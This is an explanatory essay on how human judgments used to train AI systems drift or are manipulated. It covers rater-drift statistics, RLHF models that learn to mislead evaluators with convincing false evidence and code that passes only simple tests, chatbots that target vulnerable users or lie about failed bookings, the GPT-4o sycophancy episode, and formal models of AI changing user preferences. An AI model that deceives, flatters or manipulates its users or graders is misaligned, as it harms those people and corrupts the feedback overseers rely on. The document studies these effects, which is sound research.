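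Zhang and colleagues reran the analysis without the people whose ratings of the repeated idea had changed most. The estimated drift depends heavily on which raters are included.

| People excluded | Rise in repeated idea | p-value of that rise | Rise in AI ideas | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.121 | 0.29 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.036 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
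| 4 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.36 | −0.05 |

Excluding one person lowers the estimated drift by almost a third. To move the average that far, this person's rating of the same idea must have risen by about nine points on a ten-point scale, which looks more like a misread question than a change of standards. Only one of these versions of the analysis has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The paper's account of a systematic upward drift relies on another screened group, of 57 people, in which the repeated idea's rating rose by 0.61 points and the corrected gain was −0.333. The corrected gain is more robust than the drift, because no version of the analysis shows a benefit from refitting.

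The drift may still be real, because a study of 63 people would probably miss a true shift of 0.44 points. Changes in people's ratings of the repeated idea had a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. With that much variation, a study needs about 200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size.

### The cost of a single anchor

Each participant rated only one repeated idea, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the response rate high. Changes in that idea's ratings account for most of the noise in the corrected gain, with a variance of 2.24², or about 5.0. If ratings of each AI idea varied as much, and independently, the average of six would have a variance of 5.0/6, or 0.84. The difference between the two would have a variance of about 5.9 and a standard deviation of 2.42. Dividing by √63 gives a standard error of 0.305, which matches the width of the published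 interval.

By this calculation, about 86 percent of the variance comes from the single repeated idea. Six repeated ideas per person would have cut the margin of error from 0.61 points to about 0.33. The match also suggests that changes in people's ratings of the repeated idea poorly predicted changes in their ratings of the AI ideas. If some participants had become more generous towards everything and others stricter, the subtraction would have cancelled part of the noise.

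With a standard error of 0.305, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a corrected gain of about 0.85 points, but the expected gain was at most 0.6. Detecting a gain of 0.3 with the same design would take about 500 people.

The surveys contain more anchors than this analysis used. The same people also rated some unchanged AI ideas in both rounds, giving about 175 pairs of ratings. These anchors are imperfect because the refitted evaluator chose them partly on the basis of first-round ratings, but including them would raise the number of repeated ideas per person from one to nearly four. Zhang and colleagues have published the survey responses, so other researchers could try this.

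The recurring ideas also diluted any improvement. On average, only 3.22 of the six AI ideas were new, so the new ideas would have to score about 0.54 points higher than the ones they replaced to raise the average of all six by 0.29 points.

### A gain that vanished or one that never existed

The study did not measure a gain in the first round, so it cannot show that one later vanished. Participants rated ideas chosen with the old weights in the first survey and ideas chosen with the new weights in the second. Apart from the ideas that appeared in both, nobody rated the refitted evaluator's choices by first-round standards. The second survey also didn't give anyone a set chosen with the old weights, which would have shown directly whether the new choices were better at that point.

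Zhang and colleagues conclude that people became more lenient while the importance of each criterion stayed the same. With such a level shift, an evaluator fitted to the old ratings would pick the same ideas as one fitted to the new ones, so this drift could not have destroyed a gain either. A level shift can make a useless change look like an improvement, but subtracting the shift removes that false impression.

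As further evidence that the evaluator went out of date, Zhang and colleagues report that its correlation with people's ratings was significantly weaker for the second set of ideas than for the first. A change in people's priorities would explain this, but selection alone could produce the same result. The second set consisted of ideas that the refitted evaluator had scored highly, so its scores for them probably varied less than its scores for the first set. Less variation in the scores lowers the correlation even if people judge exactly as before. For example, halving the standard deviation of the scores reduces a correlation of 0.32 to about 0.17. Some of the original 0.32 may also have reflected noise in the first-round ratings, which would not recur.

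Much of what the study shows is therefore about measurement. The AI ideas' scores rose, and the repeated idea is the only reason to doubt that the ideas had improved. If the noise was as estimated above, the 0.29-point rise had a margin of error of about 0.23, so it would have passed an ordinary significance test. A team that collected the same ratings without an anchor could have reported in good faith that the ideas had improved.

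### How firmly the priorities held

The argument that drift could not have destroyed a gain holds only if people's priorities stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the relation between each of the eight criteria and overall quality had changed between surveys, and found no significant change (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.212). But with 63 people and noisy ratings, they could easily have missed moderate changes.

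Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) handled this problem more carefully in another large study of scientists' ratings, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings of AI-generated hypotheses from scientists whose papers had inspired them. They point out that a non-significant result alone cannot distinguish a small effect from an imprecisely measured one. Where they wanted to claim that an effect was absent, they added an *equivalence test*, in which the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and then checks whether the data rule out an effect at least that large in either direction.

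The same test applies to the corrected gain at Duke. At the usual 5 percent level, equivalence requires the gain's 90 percent interval to lie entirely within the chosen limits. That interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.35. If the subtraction's assumption holds, the data rule out an improvement of half a point but not one of 0.3 points. They do not establish that the old and new selections were equally good. A claim that people's priorities are stable also needs an equivalence test, with limits set by how much the weights would have to change before the evaluator picked different ideas.

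Priorities that seem stable over 23 days may still change over years. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. It measured how strongly reviewers' scores were associated with long, non-technical words in a paper's abstract. In 2018, papers that were one standard deviation above average in their use of such words scored 0.142 standard deviations higher, after controlling for other measured features of the text. By 2025, the difference was −0.015 standard deviations.

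The papers had also changed over those years, so Zheng needed a fixed comparison. Zheng used an existing dataset of machine-written reviews of the same conference's papers, all generated in early 2025 with one family of models and one prompt. In these reviews, the association barely changed (0.080 for papers from 2018 and 0.082 for those from 2025). Zheng subtracted the trend in the machine reviews from the trend in the human ones, much as Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in the repeated idea. Unlike them, Zheng tracked the weight on a feature rather than the average score, so the method can detect a reordering.

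This subtraction itself assumes that changes in the papers push the human and machine weights in the same direction. Zheng checked this by repeating the analysis with forty lists of random words, and none produced a comparable decline. The yearly figures are noisy, though. The human weight had already fallen to 0.018 in 2020 before returning to 0.080 in 2022. Different people review each year, so the result describes a changing community and does not show that individual reviewers changed their minds. Even so, a model trained to imitate the 2018 reviews would reward a style that reviewers in 2025 no longer favoured.

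Zheng thinks long words stopped being a sign of effort once language models could produce them easily. Other priorities changed less. Reviewers rewarded variation in sentence length about as much as before, so a system tuned to old reviews would not become entirely outdated.

### A design that could separate the explanations

Zhang and colleagues recommend more rounds and note that more repeated ideas would reduce the noise. To find out whether a gain vanished, a study would also need several groups of ideas in the same survey. Researchers could collect one round of ratings and fit the evaluator's weights to them. A few days later, the same raters would rate new ideas, some chosen with the old weights and some with the fitted ones, without knowing which were which. Months later, they would rate another set of new ideas, this time including a third group chosen by an evaluator refitted to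 the more recent ratings.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of advantages over the old weights.

| Explanation | Fitted evaluator, days later | Fitted evaluator, months later | Refitted evaluator, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting never helped | None | None | None |
| Fitting helped, and judges only became more lenient | Positive | About the same | About the same |
| Fitting helped, but priorities changed | Positive | Smaller or gone | Positive |

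People would rate all groups in the same survey, so if they became more generous, every group's scores would rise and the differences between groups would not change. Comparing only unseen ideas would remove the effect of familiarity. The researchers would still include several repeated ideas to measure drift, but would no longer use them to estimate the gain. The study could also be smaller. If one person's ratings of different ideas have a standard deviation of 2.2 points and each group contains six ideas, about 140 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points in any one round.

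In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) later used this kind of same-time comparison to study a related problem. They had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 AI-generated ideas each. For each researcher, they trained a reward model on that person's ratings, then used reinforcement learning to tune a small language model to write ideas that the reward model scored highly. When the two researchers compared these ideas side by side with ideas from GPT-4.1, one preferred the tuned model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30.

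These verdicts are relative, so they need no correction for leniency. But they are weak evidence of a gain, because tossing a coin would produce at least 36 wins out of 60 about 8 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is also a different model from the one Gu and colleagues tuned, so the result does not isolate the effect of tuning. The researchers compared the ideas in only one period, so we don't know whether they would still prefer the tuned model's ideas months later.

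## When the optimised system misleads or changes the people judging it

The scientists at Duke read a handful of short research ideas, which is probably too little contact with an AI system to change what they value in research. People who talk to a chatbot every day are more exposed to its influence, and its developer may be training it to win their approval. A chatbot can win approval by giving better answers, but also by misleading people about how good its answers are or by changing what they want from an answer.

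People who have been misled keep their old standard and would withdraw their approval if they knew the facts. People whose standard has changed would not. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends televisions, and a customer who needs a certain feature rates the advice. Good advice gets a 5 (the television has the feature) and bad advice a 1 (it doesn't). Until the television arrives, the customer has to go by what they believe:

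rating = 5 × (believed chance of having the feature) + 1 × (believed chance of lacking it)

At first, a fifth of the recommended televisions have the feature and the customer knows it, so the rating is 1.8. The table shows three ways the rating can rise.

| What happens | Rating at once | Average rating after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% of the televisions now have the feature | 4.6 | 4.6 |
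| The chatbot persuades the customer that 90% have it | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| The customer comes to rate a television without it at 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Waiting for delivery exposes the false claim, but it does not show whether the televisions have improved or the customer has become less demanding. To find out, someone would have to show the customer one of the old televisions again, or ask similar customers who had never used the chatbot.

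### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to spot. One language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Evaluators checked outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

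Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models got hardly any more answers right.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
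| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance. They judged correctness throughout and tried at least as hard as before, spending 558 seconds on a typical program, up from 540. The errors had become harder to see. The story model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the three to five that an evaluator had time to write.

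These results were meant to show what ordinary training does, but a later check of the code casts doubt on that. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model was given a version of the story cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and persuasion was the main way left to raise its score.

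Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories, a newer language model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain in the other two settings. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut off, which may explain some of the programming result too.

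Wen's team replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long documents either, but the original paper doesn't mention this. The measured error rates still show that a model trained to persuade can fool people this badly. They are poor evidence of how often normal training produces such a model, because when a system can find the right answer and its reward model can recognise it, answering correctly is an easier way to score well than misleading people. The danger is greatest on tasks where the system can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it.

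### Ratings given before the outcome

Sometimes evaluators can't detect an error however carefully they look, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping chatbot, similar to the one in the example above, that could see product features the customer couldn't. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. A language model gave both sets of ratings.

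Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two versions for items that had to meet a requirement set by the researchers, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
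| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The researchers had fixed the requirements, so the fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 can't reflect a change in what people wanted. Ratings fell because people learned that the chatbot's claims were false. Ordinary checks on the ratings would not have caught the mistake earlier, because the two chatbots looked equally good at first and people asked again before seeing the outcome would presumably have given the same answers.

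### Training on users' reactions

A system trained on its users' reactions can learn what pleases each kind of person, because users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk. It has no such information about paid evaluators, who judge strangers' conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to simulate users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

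In one experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The trained system learned to identify them from details of their background and gave them harmful answers, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. This is unsurprising, because even if every answer to the vulnerable group became harmful, the share of harmful answers across all users would rise by only two percentage points.

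Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could also produce subtler behaviour. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned instead to talk users out of booking. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed their weaknesses. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can find and exploit a minority of users who reward harmful answers, if one exists, but not how many real users would reward them.

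The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case with real users. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company gave more weight to users' approval in the trial than to the unease of some expert testers. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

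OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

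Users therefore liked the model in a short test, but complaints followed within days of its full release. This could have happened without anyone's standards changing. The people who complained may not be the people who liked the model in the test, and a flattering reply that pleases someone once can become irritating with repetition. People who saw screenshots of absurd praise would also have learned something about the model that they couldn't learn from a single pleasant conversation. OpenAI has not published separate tests of each change, so it is unknown how much the clicks contributed to the problem.

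Other evidence suggests that human feedback favours flattery less strongly than the episode implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three large preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena votes, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent, with ties in the rest. This gap of 8.6 points compares with 10.6 in a dataset from Anthropic and 1.5 in one collected across five countries to capture diverse values.

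Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country dataset. So how much judges favour flattery depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. Even a weak average preference can matter once a system is optimised for it.

### Weeks with a friendly or flattering AI

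To find out whether a system changes people's standards, researchers have to follow the same people over time and compare them with others who used a different system. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this with 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They directly adjusted one language model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

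After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose at about the same rate. Ratings of helpfulness did not follow this pattern, and the warm versions were never rated more helpful overall. A pure level shift would have moved the ratings of both versions together, so the change looks more like the beginning of a reordering, in which warmth counts for less. A developer who trained on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

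In this case, exposure to the system made people harder to please, but their sadness at ending conversations also grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. People can want something more while enjoying it less, so a company that rewarded its system for return visits might keep adding warmth even when its ratings gave it reason not to.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested whether sycophantic AI changes how people judge each other. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, in which a sycophantic AI affirmed the user's views and a neutral one presented several perspectives. The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day, and the rest were in a group without one.

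At the end of the study, users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. The difference is small. A randomly chosen user of the neutral AI would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic AI about 56 percent of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. Users of the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people around them. This gap was narrower than among users of the neutral AI, and the statistical analysis linked it to the lower satisfaction. Feeling easily understood by a chatbot may have raised what users expected of their friends, much as better chatbots may have made old ones look worse to Arena voters.

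The sycophantic AI did not measurably reduce people's intellectual humility, and in a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not increase how much they blamed the other party in a conflict. The evidence on how people's views of the AI change is also mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly better understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI as the weeks passed, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial a similar measure fell for every version. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so nobody can yet say which pattern is typical.

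People may also return to an AI because they have learned something about it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them one at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. Someone who expected the AI to be clumsy and found it competent has corrected a belief, but may still have the same standard for good support. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

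These experiments mainly measured feelings about the AI and about other people. Researchers could test more directly whether AI changes the reference by having two groups rank the same answers before and after using different systems for several weeks, without knowing where the answers came from. If the groups' rankings were similar at the start but different at the end, the systems would have changed people's priorities.

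### Flattering advice that still informs

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a flattering adviser pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. It covered 30 kinds of decision, including investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. The 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI.

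The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people with opposite leanings who used the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the groups to move further apart. On tasks with a right answer, the AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Matters of taste have no right answer, so convergence alone doesn't show that people chose better.

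Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount flattery they expect. If an adviser always adds two points of praise, a regular client can subtract two and still learn something from the rest. Only praise beyond the usual amount misleads the client. In line with this, people converged less with an AI told to be more sycophantic, but they ended up no further apart than with no AI. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. On this account, a sudden increase in flattery, as in the GPT-4o update, would do more harm than a familiar amount.

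Trust may weaken this defence. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human advisers. An evaluator who has often seen a system be right may check it less carefully, even if they would still reject any error they noticed.

People may want an AI to agree with them only up to a point, which would explain why studies seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's users, however, found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that moderate warmth appealed most. If so, accurate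 ratings would stop rewarding flattery at some point, but a reward model that had learned only that agreement is good might keep rewarding it.

### A loop between people and models

The examples described so far involve a system influencing its users. If developers train the next system on those users' judgments, the users influence that system in turn. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop can make a whole population confident of something false.

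In their model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps collecting independent evidence and tells the AI their current view. The AI combines these views and reports the result to everyone. The AI weights each person's view by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's view by λ₂, where 0 means ignoring a view and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the AI's report as fresh evidence although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

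Whether this matters depends on what happens to confidence on one trip around the loop. One unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ units to each of the *N* − 1 people, and the AI then takes back a fraction λ₁ from each of them. The unit returns as

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Chance errors from the early rounds outweigh everything learned later, and the group settles on a wrong number with probability 1. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the group reaches the truth. Raising both weights to 0.2 makes the product 4, so the group settles on a wrong number.

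Having millions of users does not necessarily make the threshold easy to cross, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. It describes estimates of a fact, whereas a preference has no true value to estimate. The double counting still applies to preferences, so a developer who treats this year's judgments as independent confirmation of last year's may be measuring last year's AI model a second time.

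Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that discussed political and social questions through a shared AI authority. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. The agents were told how much to trust the authority, so the simulation provides little evidence of how readily people would trust one.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They then checked whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity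 began to fall faster after all three switches they could test.

The overall trends were less consistent. Diversity in these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. In an analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of diversity showed a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the one in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks. The logs record what people typed about, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed and even weaker evidence of how they would judge an answer. The logs also don't show that the new versions had learned from users of the old ones, which a feedback loop would require.

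If the loop exists, cleaner data will not remove it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that developers can filter out machine-written text and commission new work from people, but those people may already have formed their views with an AI's help. They also concede that nobody knows how common this is, because most studies record what people say about their use of AI and few observe them relying on it for important decisions. Developers can learn from new judgments what people want now, but not what those people would have wanted without the earlier models.

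## Which judgment should count when people's preferences change

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Some weeks later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant has an accurate record of what she wanted both times, but its developer still has to decide which request it should follow. Carroll and colleagues give a version of this example and also describe a worse case, in which the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant spent those weeks soothing her worries about her health, because that raised her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well would have, and she is now sincerely content with the burgers.

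Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every judgment a person could come to hold and what would cause each one. Nobody knows this about anyone, but the assumption separates the question of whose judgment should count from the problems of measurement.

### A judge who is part of the process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions the system can take, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with one for each state of mind the person could be in. They call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, and it has five parts:

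- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the states of mind that the person could reach
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step

An AI's actions can change a person's preferences, and therefore how that person evaluates the AI. The reward function representing their preferences at one time also evaluates steps that occur when their preferences are different. A person can therefore object today to something they would welcome next year.

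The state of mind θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. If a chatbot misleads one customer about a television, and another customer stops caring about the feature the television lacks, the formalism therefore treats both as people with a new θ.

A policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal for θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of *R*_θ. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for every state of mind the person could reach:

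there is no π that maximises E[Σ *R*_θ(*s*_t, *a*_t, *s*_t+1)] for every θ in Θ

Only a reordering can create this ambiguity, because a level shift leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary state of mind. Bob's scores depend on which of these states he is in.

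| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises approval as Bob gives it at each step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they maximise clicks. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, because ordinary Bob is still the judge. Every later one earns 100. Over *H* steps, the totals are

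always influence: −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

never influence: 10*H*

Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. The two Bobs disagree about which course is better over ten steps.

| Policy over ten steps | Approval as given | All ten steps judged by ordinary Bob | All ten steps judged by the believer |
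|---|---|---|---|
| Never influence | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always influence | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Ordinary Bob objects to all ten steps, including those he would enjoy, but approval as given counts his objection only once.

A defender of this rule could say that if Bob really dreaded becoming a believer, he would have scored the first step lower. Even with a score of −1,000, the rule would still favour influence over 13 steps or more. Bob could lower his score further for longer horizons, but the believer could raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this bidding never ends.

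Maximising approval as given can override even a unanimous preference. In another of their examples, a person in one state of mind gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Influence moves the person into a second state of mind, in which the scores are 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them until the last step earns 185.

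A person in one of these two states of mind rates every option 20 points higher than in the other. A system rewarded for ratings or thumbs-up clicks therefore has an incentive to move people into the higher-rating state, but this shift would not change their choices between pairs of options.

### Holding people to their first judgment

A developer could instead fit a reward model to a snapshot of a person's initial judgments and keep optimising it indefinitely. This protects Bob if he is in his ordinary state when the developer collects his judgments. But if someone else has already made him believe conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them to him, and if he recovers, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot tuned to his initial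 judgments would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie again might not help, because someone who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

Optimising the initial judgment does not even guarantee that the system will leave a person's preferences unchanged. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one. A system optimising for his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

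Drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from having experiences that would change those values. In the paper's model of a population, stronger anchoring to past preferences left people worse off across a range of conditions, though updating the AI's picture of its users faster could offset some of the harm.

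### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which judgment an AI system should satisfy.

| Notion, and the judgment that counts | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: the person's view at each moment | The experience of whoever is living through that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward: the person's view at the end | The benefit of hindsight | Ignores earlier objections, so persuasion can pay even over one step |
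| Initial reward: the person's view at the start | The wishes the person began with | Locks people in, and can still push them into lives they dislike |
| Natural shifts reward: the views they would have developed without the AI | Growth that owes nothing to the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward: the view at each moment, provided preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the AI | Freedom from any influence | Rules out welcome influence, and often leaves nothing to do |
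| Myopic reward: the current view of the next step only | Safety from long-range schemes | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward: one view chosen as correct | The person's best or most considered self | Someone has to choose that view, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD: every view the person could reach | Each possible self, since none may end up worse off than if the AI did nothing | A single dissenting view can block all action |

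Training on human feedback fits more than one row. InstructGPT's evaluators judged each answer after reading all of it, which resembles final reward, but the training optimised only one answer at a time, which resembles myopic reward. Both comparisons are loose because a real dataset mixes judgments from many people in many states of mind.

Carroll and colleagues tried the rules on Bob, Derek, a news feed that can serve clickbait and an AI personal trainer. They judged that only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoided clearly bad behaviour in all four cases. Both did so by recommending inaction every time, which for the feed meant showing ordinary news.

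The condition behind ParetoUD is called *unambiguous desirability*. It requires the policy to have at least as high an expected total as inaction in the eyes of every reachable self:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This sometimes allows the AI to act. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so persuading Taylor into either career qualifies. But Θ also includes states of mind that only manipulation could produce, so Bob the believer can veto what the AI does for ordinary Bob, even if Bob never becomes a believer.

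The personal trainer example shows why a better formula is unlikely to solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a nudge to exercise would energise her. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same scores and transitions, so a rule that uses only those has to treat the two cases alike. But many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

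A fuller model could distinguish the two cases, for example by recording that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that talks to people about any topic. The argument shows that an acceptable rule would need information that approval scores don't contain, though it doesn't prove that no such rule exists.

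### Parfit on past and future desires

The example of the poet comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked what a person has most reason to do when their desires change. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares two theories. The *self-interest theory* gives equal weight to every part of a person's life. In one version, people should do whatever best fulfils the desires they have over their whole lives. The *present-aim theory* counts only what they want when they act.

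Parfit argues against the self-interest theory by drawing an analogy between "I" and "now". The theory allows me to favour my own desires over other people's, since a reason for me need not be a reason for you. But I also make each decision at a particular time. If I may ignore desires that are not mine, it is hard to see why I may not also ignore desires that are not mine now. A reason can therefore lapse when the aim behind it changes. On this view, Derek's youthful ambition gives him no reason to keep writing once he has lost it, and the approval of a future believer gives ordinary Bob no reason to become one.

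An assistant built on the present-aim theory would serve the user's current desires and reconsider at every step. It would not convert Bob, but if he became a believer by some other route, it would help him remain one. It would also order Alice's burger. Parfit was writing about people's reasons for their own actions, whereas an assistant can also affect the desires it will later consult. One variant, the *critical* present-aim theory, counts only those present desires that are not irrational and that the person would still have if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. That might exclude the believer's desires, but the developer would have to decide which desires are irrational.

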